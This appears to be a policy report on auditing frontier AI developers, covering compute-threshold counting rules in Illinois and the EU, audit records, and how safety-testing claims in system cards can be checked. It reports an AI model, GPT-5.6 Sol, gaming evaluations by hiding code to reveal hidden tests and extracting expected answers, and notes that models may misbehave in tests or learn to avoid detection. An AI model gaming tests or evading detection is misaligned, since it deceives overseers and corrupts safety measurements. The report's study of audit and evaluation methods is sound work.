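Firm D crosses the 10^26 threshold only if the synthetic data counts. Given its revenue, crossing would make it a large frontier developer in Illinois, required to publish a framework and have an annual audit. If the synthetic data doesn't count, the firm has no duties there.

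The Illinois General Assembly's text counts computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data. Firm D could argue that the computing used to generate its data doesn't count because it wrote the data before the training run began. The state could reply that the law covers the computing used to train a model, and that the count "shall include" the listed stages, which leaves room for others. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, a developer has an incentive to choose the reading under which the law doesn't apply to it.

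The European Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. Their general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the AI Act's recitals give generating synthetic data as an example. The guidelines also list computing that developers may leave out.

| Computing used for | Illinois text | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
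| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including text the developer discarded |
| Synthetic data that anyone can obtain | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs this one learns to imitate | Not mentioned | Need not count |
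| Training a separate model to score answers in reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Safety tests | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Permitted error | None stated | 30% of the reported estimate |

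Under the Commission's rules, Firm D's total is 1.07×10^26. This doesn't change its status in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25, but Firm D would be covered in Illinois if the state adopted the same rules.

The entry on repeated calculations could matter as much as the one on synthetic data. Illinois counts "integer or floating-point operations", which, read literally, includes repeated ones. If Firm D's chips redid every forward pass once, they would perform a third more operations in the main run, or about 2×10^25. On that reading, Firm D would be over the threshold without any synthetic data. Legislators probably did not intend a developer's need for an audit to depend on how it saves memory.

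The Commission's more detailed rules also leave ways to reduce a total. A European developer with a total of 1.1×10^25, including 2×10^24 used to generate synthetic data, could drop below the threshold by releasing that data to the public. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other text on the internet. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also covers data the developer knows it made itself. The rule on parent models allows something similar. A developer could train a very large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one whose own total stays low. In Illinois, the large model would still make the developer a frontier developer, but the small one would need no report of its own.

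Some developers buy synthetic data generated by another company's model. If the data is private, the Commission's rules count the operations that produced it toward the buyer's total. The buyer usually doesn't know how many parameters the other model has or what chips it ran on, so it would have to guess at part of that total.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which would count operations that directly adjust the model's parameters and those whose output is useful only for training that model, such as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. They would exclude text that a developer could reuse to train something else, though they acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's mention of synthetic data. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. Firm D's synthetic data makes up 14%, so either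 exemption could cover it. Such a rule is cheaper to follow and easier to check, but it would miss a growing share of compute if developers keep shifting it from the main training run to producing data.

Later updates can also take a model over the threshold. Suppose Firm D is still at 9.2×10^25 when it releases the model, then uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning over the following year. Illinois counts that towards the total, so Firm D becomes a frontier developer months after the release. This has become more likely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to the computing for Llama 3, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computing for its R1 model in the stages after the main run.

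### What a 30% margin does near the line

The Commission asks that a developer's estimate be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. It allows this margin because developers sometimes have to estimate before training has finished. In return, they must document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

If Firm D reports 1.07×10^26, the true figure could be between 7.5×10^25 and 1.39×10^26. If it leaves out the synthetic data and reports 9.2×10^25, the range is 6.4×10^25 to 1.2×10^26. Both ranges include 10^26. The permitted error is about twice the compute attributed to the synthetic data, so even full agreement on what to count might not settle whether Firm D is above 10^26.

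For most developers, the margin doesn't affect which side of the Illinois line they are on. A developer that reports 5×10^26 is over the line even if its figure is 30% too high, and one that reports 4×10^25 is under it even if its figure is 30% too low. An error of the permitted size could change the result only for developers that report between about 7.7×10^25 and 1.43×10^26.

Illinois sets no margin for error in compute estimates, so a developer that honestly estimates 9.9×10^25 has no obligations, although it may well have crossed the 10^26 threshold. A developer near the threshold is therefore better off with a vague estimate. Illinois could instead presume that a developer is covered once its estimate reaches 7.7×10^25, unless the developer can show with better records that it stayed below 10^26. This would bring in a few developers who are really under the threshold, but it would also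 give them a reason to measure carefully.

### The records an auditor could use

An auditor checking Firm D's main run would probably start by asking for both estimates. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both, because two figures are harder to understate than one. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

The comparison can be weaker than it looks, though. Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes each second and its active parameters. If Firm D does this and puts the result into the hardware formula, the chips, the seconds and the peak speed all cancel out, leaving the architecture estimate again. The two figures will then agree even if Firm D has lied about its token count.

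The auditor can also use these numbers to check whether the implied utilisation is plausible. Training on 25 trillion tokens over 90 days with 20,000 chips implies 39% utilisation, which is normal. If Firm D had claimed only 15 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 23%, which is low but still within the usual range. Firm D could therefore understate its main run by 40% without failing the test, so the auditor needs more than records that are consistent with each other.

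Job logs are the most informative records. They show which task ran on which chips and for how long, and the training software's logs show how many tokens the model had processed at each point. No other record connects the chips to a particular model. However, the developer produces and stores these logs and names the tasks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could present the parts of one large training run as several unrelated runs. The logs can also be overwhelming, since some piece of hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues, who suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. An auditor would then have to sample the underlying logs to check the averages.

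An inventory of chips gives an upper limit on training compute. If Firm D had owned only 12,000 H100s and trained for 90 days, it could not have exceeded 9.2×10^25 operations in the main run, even at full speed. With 20,000 chips the limit is 1.54×10^26, so the inventory alone doesn't show that the main run was below 10^26. An inventory also leaves out rented chips, and it doesn't show what the chips were doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for serving customers and 20% for training, but uses all of it for one training run. The true total would then be five times the declared one.

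Cloud invoices have the advantage of coming from another company. Cloud providers normally bill by the chip-hour, so Firm D's main run would appear as 43.2 million chip-hours. An auditor could ask the provider to confirm the number directly, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. The provider may also have data on how the chips were connected and how much traffic passed between them, which helps to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use. But a developer can split its work among several providers and show the auditor only some of the bills. Some developers also own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud provider, in which case the confirmation isn't independent.

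A developer would find it hard to explain away power records that show a cluster running at full load during a month when it was supposedly idle. Power records are much less useful for counting operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the type of operation, how much data is moved, the chip's clock speed and even the weather. Meta noticed its training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day. A meter for the whole building also includes the power used by cooling and other equipment, and an auditor would have to make sure that no backup generator was supplying power that the meter missed.

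| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which chips worked on which task, and for how long | The developer keeps them and can divide one run into several |
| Chip inventory | The most operations the developer's own chips could have performed | Omits rented chips; doesn't show what the chips did |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours bought, confirmed by another company | Other providers' bills may be missing; the provider may belong to the same group |
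| Power records | When a cluster was busy, and roughly how busy | Energy doesn't translate simply into operations |

An auditor could also rerun a short part of the training under a profiler, software that counts operations. This would settle arguments about the formula, such as how many operations the long texts add, but it wouldn't show how long the real run lasted.

Employees may be the best check on whether the records are complete. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, any of whom might know that a declaration was false. Illinois's AI law protects employees who report violations, but only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs knows more about the number of operations than most safety staff do, but might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

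With access to all of this, a competent auditor could probably say with confidence that Firm D's main run took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The auditor would find it much harder to say the same about the firm's complete total, because the answer depends on the counting rules and on small differences in utilisation.

### Research on measuring compute directly

Most recent research on verifying compute comes from people interested in international agreements, where one country has to assume that another may cheat. Baker and colleagues propose what they call compute accounting. An inspector works out how many chip-hours a data centre had available, then how many of them the declared work can explain:

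chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If a developer used many more chip-hours than its declared operations account for, it may have been training something it didn't declare. Firm D's main run used 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, its declared 6.0×10^25 operations would take 42.1 million, leaving only 1.1 million unaccounted for.

However, the inspector doesn't know that utilisation was 40%. The inspector should assume that a developer uses its chips efficiently, because otherwise an efficient developer could hide extra work. Utilisation of about 50% is common in training. At that rate, the declared work accounts for only 33.7 million chip-hours and leaves 9.5 million unexplained, enough for another 1.7×10^25 operations. Firm D is honest, but its somewhat low utilisation makes it look as if it may be hiding a large training run.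 To address this problem, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help developers become more efficient, or record the pattern of power use that each type of work produces.

Other researchers want to build the count into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates of the work they had done. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a secure processor attached to each chip would pass on a "receipt" with every intermediate result, recording the computing used to produce it. The receipts would have to track where the operations came from to avoid counting any twice. This design is attractive because the count would carry over from one stage of a model's development to the next, including the generation of any synthetic data, and the auditor wouldn't need to trust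 the developer's labels for its computing jobs.

It would not remove the legal question, since someone would still have to decide which receipts to add up. The hardware was not ready either. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that many of these technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack, and that until the technical methods improved, a determined developer could probably evade them. They considered whistleblower programmes and interviews much closer to usable. Auditors of a company that faces fines and has outside investors can probably accept weaker evidence than arms inspectors would, so they needn't wait for new chips.

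Some of the research may help auditors catch developers who say their chips are serving customers when the chips are training a model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a way to check inference, which means running a finished model. It estimates that the checks would need about 0.001% of the daily computing of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many different models, or about 0.16% on its most pessimistic assumptions. If these estimates hold up, an auditor could test a developer's claims about inference with little extra computing, and would then have less unexplained chip time to account for.

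### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers without access to a developer's records can still estimate training compute, but the quality of their estimates depends mostly on what the developer has published. Meta disclosed that it used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. To perform the 3.8×10^25 operations that the architecture formula gives, those chips would need about 68 days at 40% utilisation, 45 days at 60% and 136 days at 20%. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so the estimate of 3.8×10^25 operations is believable.

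The same test would expose a large error. A claim of 3.8×10^24 would imply a run of about a week, and a claim of 3.8×10^26 would imply one of almost two years. But the test could not distinguish 3.8×10^25 from 3.0×10^25. It also relies on Meta's own statements about its chips and its model, so a consistent set of false statements would pass.

The 1.4-fold average gap in Epoch AI's data is a favourable case, because it comes from models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. When researchers had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods still usually agreed to within a factor of two, according to earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite. But two estimates can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they share a guess. If Firm D's model had two trillion parameters in total and an outsider, without knowing how many were active, assumed that all of them were, the estimate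 for the main run would be 3.0×10^26, five times too high.

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from a model's test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could help regulators choose whom to inspect, but it is poor evidence that a figure is false, because a more efficient training method would produce the same pattern as an understated figure.

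Outside estimates can therefore catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, and perhaps one that is wrong by a factor of three. Firm D is arguing about 14% of its total, and only someone with access to its records could help resolve that.

### Who has to disclose the figure

In the EU, regulators are entitled to the training-compute figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations, and must supply information showing this. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of their computing, training time and energy use, and to give it to the authorities on request. The EU code of practice puts these items on a standard form, which signatories keep for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code encourages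 but does not require signatories to publish the information, so the public may never see the figure.

California and Illinois use compute to decide which developers their laws cover but don't require them to report the figure. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under California's law, and reporting a compute figure is not among them. New York's law is similar, so it presumably omits the figure too. Illinois doesn't list the figure as a required part of either the report on a new model or the annual registration, although the registration must contain "all the information required by the Agency", which might allow the emergency management agency to add it. According to CalMatters, California's expert panel wants developers to disclose the computing used to automate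 AI development, which is a different quantity from training compute.

This leaves a gap in the Illinois audit. A developer that estimates its training compute at below 10^26 has no auditor and files nothing, so nobody routinely checks the estimate. A compute figure would make little difference to the duties of developers far above the threshold. It matters most for a company like Firm D, but Illinois would not learn that Firm D had made an estimate.

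Illinois could close most of this gap without extending the audit. It could require any developer with enough revenue to count as large to file its calculation once a model passes, say, 5×10^25 operations, showing the inputs to both formulas and what it left out. Developers that sell in Europe should already have most of this information, because the Commission expects them to document their methods and assumptions. The state could then send auditors only to developers whose estimates are so close to 10^26 that the counting rules or the margin of error could determine whether they exceed it.

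## What can be checked in a safety-testing claim

An auditor of a compute figure has one number to check. A safety-testing claim usually combines four statements:

1. The developer ran the test.
2. The developer ran it as described.
3. Someone who repeated the test would get much the same result.
4. The result supports the developer's conclusion about risk.

Each statement is harder to verify than the one before it, and experts may disagree about the fourth even after seeing everything the developer has. If an audit report doesn't separate them, readers may assume that a check of the first also covers the fourth.

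### One claim from a system card

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains a typical claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model.

OpenAI gave Sol 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Sol scored 55.5%. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Partly because of this result, OpenAI treats Sol as "High" in biological risk, meaning that the model might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

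This case is easier than most because a developer has little to gain from exaggerating how dangerous its model is. An auditor would still need quite different things to check each of the four statements.

| Statement | Records | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | Dated logs of questions, answers and scores; a list of all runs, including unpublished ones | The system that stores test results; the staff who ran the test |
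| It ran the test as described | Prompts, settings, time limits and scoring rules; any changes to the original plan | The questions and the testing software; a way to compare the tested model with the released one |
| Someone else would get the same result | Scores for each run; records of any outside data or tools the model used | The same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off; enough computing to rerun the test |
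| The result supports the conclusion | The reasoning that links the score to a risk; the thresholds and the dates they were set; results that point the other way | Experts in the subject; the people who made the decision; a version of the model without safeguards, for different tests |

### Checking the test against its description

To confirm that OpenAI ran the virology test, an auditor would ask for the logs and rescore a few dozen answers by hand. The published score is 55.5%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 350 gives that figure, since 194 would be 55.4% and 195 would be 55.7%. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, so the auditor should expect several sets of logs.

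Runs that a developer left out are harder to find. A developer that wanted a model to look safe could run a test ten times with different prompts and publish only the lowest score, and every log behind that score would be genuine. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, includes questions about any unreported tests of earlier versions of a model and any legal or strategic limits on publication.

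An auditor could compare the published tests with the full list of jobs on the developer's systems, then talk to the people who ran them. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo argued that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that access to people matters most. He overstates this for logs, which an auditor can search with software, but an engineer may well remember a run that nobody wrote down.

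A developer can also commit to a test plan in advance. It writes down the questions, settings and scoring rules, runs the document through a program that produces a short code called a hash, and publishes only the hash before the test. Any later change to the document would produce a different hash, so an auditor can confirm that the plan is the original one without the public seeing the questions. The *Evaluation Cards* template has a place for developers to record these commitments.

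Developers also misdescribe their tests by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally charted scores on the public test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, and stated that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic later disclosed that it had trained on a mixture of both sets, so the model had probably seen at least some of the test puzzles. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

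Later corrections were smaller. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the stated token limit for one test from one million to unlimited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally had the wrong model's name on several charts and the wrong effort level on one result. An auditor could catch such errors before publication by comparing the text with the test's settings files. This takes patience but no special knowledge of biology or cyberattacks.

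An auditor may need to follow up even when a developer describes its testing accurately. OpenAI disclosed that technical problems limited it to running 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. The missing six make up 15% of the test, so an auditor would want to know whether they were unusually easy or hard.

### Why results move

SecureBio ran its own tests on Sol and reported a best score of 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test, which appears to use the same or very similar questions. With the biological content filters switched off, it tested two earlier versions of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. Its score differs from OpenAI's by about seven questions in 350. Both scores are far above 31%, so the difference doesn't affect OpenAI's decision. It would have mattered if OpenAI had scored 32% and SecureBio 30%.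 An auditor therefore has to decide in advance how close a second result must be to the first, and this should depend on how near the score is to a threshold.

Test results vary for several reasons, including how thoroughly testers try to draw out a model's capabilities. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer attempts might bring out more. It also reports scores at several levels of reasoning effort. A low score from a cursory test can be reproducible, because another tester who makes as little effort will get the same score. The software around a model may also affect results, and measuring that effect takes a lot of testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used 60,112 scored answers to compare six models in four configurations on four safety tests.

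How a test is scored can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, models sometimes refuse to answer. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 83.8% when it counted them as right, so the treatment of refusals alone determined whether the score exceeded the test's 80% threshold. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting refusals as right, to avoid underestimating a model that knows the answer but declines to give it.

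How researchers analyse the scores can also affect their conclusions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight models by how consistent their output was, then checked whether its conclusions held under reasonable changes to the analysis. Only one remained strongly supported. A different rule for merging batches of results changed four of the eight rows and moved the headline figure by 7.1 points.

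Sampling adds random error, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured how far a safety score from a few runs typically strays from a score based on ten. For the models it classed as safe, the score from a single run was off by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the score from nine runs was off by 0.9. The 0.9 figure somewhat understates the error, because the nine runs were among the ten used for comparison. But the 8.3-point error is a good reason for an auditor to distrust any score from a single run.

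Some tests are too expensive to repeat many times. The UK government's AI Security Institute had Sol attempt a simulated attack on a company network ten times, and Sol succeeded seven times. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

The model may also change. OpenAI takes its comparison scores for older models from recent versions of those models, and warns that these scores may differ from the ones in earlier system cards. Two different published scores for a model with the same name can therefore both be correct. To repeat the test, an auditor needs the exact version the developer tested, which the developer may no longer run. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of a model's outputs to check that the model they tested is the one on sale.

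Keeping the model fixed may still not be enough to reproduce a test result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and repeated the test after five days, using settings meant to remove randomness from the models' own output. About a fifth of the "fail" verdicts changed, partly because the models relied on live online services that had changed. Leaving out the 77 of 423 questions with unstable verdicts lowered the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by four or five points each but kept the three in the same order. The stable ranking is of limited help to a safety auditor because developers' thresholds depend on scores.

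Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

### METR's three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not the time the model spends working. A model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

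Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard software. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

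| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts can be defended. Sol didn't solve the tasks it cheated on, so counting them as failures follows the rules of the test. But it might have solved some of them without cheating, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, though finding an exploit also takes skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR, so this option is less neutral than it sounds. With them left out, the interval runs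 from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. An auditor with the logs could probably reproduce all three and confirm METR's arithmetic, but would still not know how capable the model is. The amount of cheating also depends on the test, and METR thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect it. In its own cyberattack tests, the AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples, compared with 15% for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

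A developer could reduce the problem by choosing its rule for scoring cheating before the test and, whenever cheating is common, publishing the score under all three rules. If all three scores fell on the same side of a threshold, the choice of rule wouldn't matter. When they are as far apart as Sol's, the developer probably shouldn't rely on any of them.

METR nonetheless judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That reasoning is sensible, but it relies mostly on evidence other than the test. An auditor would need to see those other scores and find out how OpenAI produced them.

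OpenAI's summary in the system card mentions the cheating and reports that METR did not consider the result robust, but it gives none of the three numbers. An auditor who checked only the summary's accuracy would find little to object to, but a reader still wouldn't learn how far apart the estimates were.

### Flawed questions in SWE-bench Verified

With Sol, the testers knew that their measurement had failed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was in wide use for about 18 months, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models, before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) set out how many of its problems were faulty. OpenAI tracks progress in this kind of ability as part of its framework for severe risks.

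Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request for open-source software. The model is given the report or request and the code, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. If an engineer flagged a fault, another team checked it.

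They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description never mentioned that name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

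OpenAI chose to examine problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest score a model could honestly get would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes that weren't in the problem description. OpenAI then probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could recall details of some problems or their solutions. A score could therefore look reasonable even if faulty tests had lowered it and the model's memory had raised it.

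Reproducing the score would not have exposed either error, because a second laboratory using the same problems would have got the same wrong score. OpenAI found the faults by having people read the problems. This took at least 828 individual reviews for little more than a quarter of the set. A test that rejects correct work is a particular concern in safety testing because it can make a model look less capable than it is.

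OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. But the news aggregator NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public problems, too.

### From a score to a conclusion about risk

An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran the virology test as described and that SecureBio's score was close enough without establishing whether a model that answers written questions better than most virologists would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI reasons that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially knowledge that people pick up by doing the work. It ran four tests of such knowledge, and its new models exceeded the warning threshold on three. On the fourth, which asks models to find errors in published laboratory procedures, Sol scored 43.5%, below the threshold of 54%.

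OpenAI treats its "High" rating as a precaution and says studies in real laboratories could change it. It also suspects that two of the three tests above the line are saturated, so they may no longer distinguish well between strong models. An auditor can check how OpenAI reached its decision, but can't confirm that Sol would help a novice. Dated records could show whether OpenAI chose the 31% threshold before it saw Sol's score and whether it followed its own rules. The system card shows whether OpenAI published the result that pointed the other way.

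In the same card, OpenAI concluded that Sol is below "Critical" in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, partly because Sol fell short on all three tests for that level. On the test of predicting how well altered virus shells will package, Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI based on expert advice and calls preliminary. Sol would have met a threshold of 0.5, and it might have met the actual one with better elicitation. An auditor should therefore spend more time on a low score that supports a claim of safety than on a high score that leads a developer to add safeguards.

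The Frontier Model Forum describes a stronger check, in which an outside group uses a different method to see whether a safety conclusion still holds. A laboratory study comparing novices with and without access to the model would test OpenAI's conclusion much better than another run of the same 350 questions. But it would take far longer and cost far more, so few auditors could do one for each new model.

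Evidence from outside the tests can change a conclusion too. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Auditors need incident reports as well as test logs, because an auditor who looked only at scores would have missed the main reason for the new rating.

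### Standards for reporting and testing

Much of the work on standards in 2025 and 2026 has been about what developers should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It criticizes developers for claiming that a model scored above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. OpenAI's virology claim is better because it gives the number of experts, their average score and the source of the threshold. The standard also lets a developer keep hazardous details private and have a third party attest to them, which would give an auditor a clear task.

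*EvalCards* (2025) lists what other researchers would need to reconstruct a test, including the prompts, the scoring measure and the languages tested. The *Evaluation Cards* template covers unpublished runs and differences between the tested and released versions of a model in more detail. If developers followed all three, an auditor could check the first two statements in a claim fairly quickly and would have most of the information needed to try to check the third. Following all three would still not establish what score is dangerous.

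Several bodies are working on how to test and audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has issued a first standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the result, and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum has published early guidance on good practice, and the UK's AI Security Institute has issued guidelines on elicitation. Formal standards bodies have concentrated on management. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, not its separate rules on general-purpose models.

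As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. An auditor judging a developer's conclusions must therefore choose the criteria, and another auditor might choose different ones.

### Process and substance

One response is to audit only process for now, checking that the developer ran the tests it committed to in its framework, kept proper records and had the right people approve the release. Two auditors who read the same records should mostly agree, which answers TechNet's objection that the Illinois audits would be too subjective. METR's evaluation of Sol partly supports this approach. If METR could not get a reliable measurement with its own tests, a general audit firm is unlikely to do better.

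METR also found evidence about OpenAI's process useful. OpenAI had monitored the model's internal use, avoided training it in ways that might encourage it to hide its intentions, and told METR about incidents. METR took this as a sign that the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. But it warned that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

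Critics reply that an audit of process alone checks only paperwork. Helen Brand, the head of the accountancy body ACCA, wrote in a report by the accounting firm EY that AI assessments must be more than checklists. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow audit can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that assessors should examine both process and outcomes.

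SWE-bench Verified is strong evidence for the critics. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the team kept 500. An auditor of that process would have found good records and qualified reviewers, but could still have approved a test with at least 82 faulty problems.

Auditors can already check substance as well as process by rerunning some of the tests, which doesn't require agreement on what score is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues include reruns in the second of their four levels of assurance and expect them to expose developers that publish only their favourable results. Auditors could also have experts read a sample of the test questions, as OpenAI did, to catch faults that a rerun would miss.

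A law could therefore require auditors to report on each of the four statements separately. For the virology claim, an auditor might confirm that OpenAI ran the test and described it accurately, and report that an outside group's score was within about two points of OpenAI's. The auditor could also report when OpenAI set the threshold for its conclusion about risk and whether it followed its own rules, without endorsing the "High" rating. If a laboratory study later showed that Sol gave novices no real help, OpenAI would have to revise its rating, but the auditor's findings would still be correct.

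## What an auditor's conclusion promises

An auditor who has checked a figure still has to decide how strongly to vouch for it. Accountants use a few fixed forms of conclusion, each requiring a different amount of work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, including compliance with a law. A newer standard, ISSA 5000, replaces it for sustainability reports on 15 December 2026, but ISAE 3000 will still cover everything else, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). An auditor of AI developers' figures following international standards would therefore start with ISAE 3000.

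### Three reports on one figure

Firm D, the invented developer near the Illinois compute threshold, shows how the conclusions differ. Suppose Illinois had issued rules that count the main training run and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. Firm D reports 9.2×10^25 operations under these rules and hires an auditor.

| Engagement | Typical work | How the report might read | An error it could miss |
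|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The checks on an agreed list, and no others | "We compared the chip-hours in Firm D's calculation with its cloud provider's invoices. Both show 43.2 million." | Firm D also rented chips from a second provider, which the list didn't mention |
| Limited assurance | Questions to staff, plausibility checks, a few records | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Firm D's total of 9.2×10^25 operations departs materially from the counting rules." | Firm D understated its training tokens by 40%, and the implied utilisation still looked possible |
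| Reasonable assurance | The same, plus tests of the firm's controls, larger samples and confirmation from outsiders | "In our opinion, Firm D's total of 9.2×10^25 operations complies, in all material respects, with the counting rules." | Several managers hid a training run and falsified the logs |

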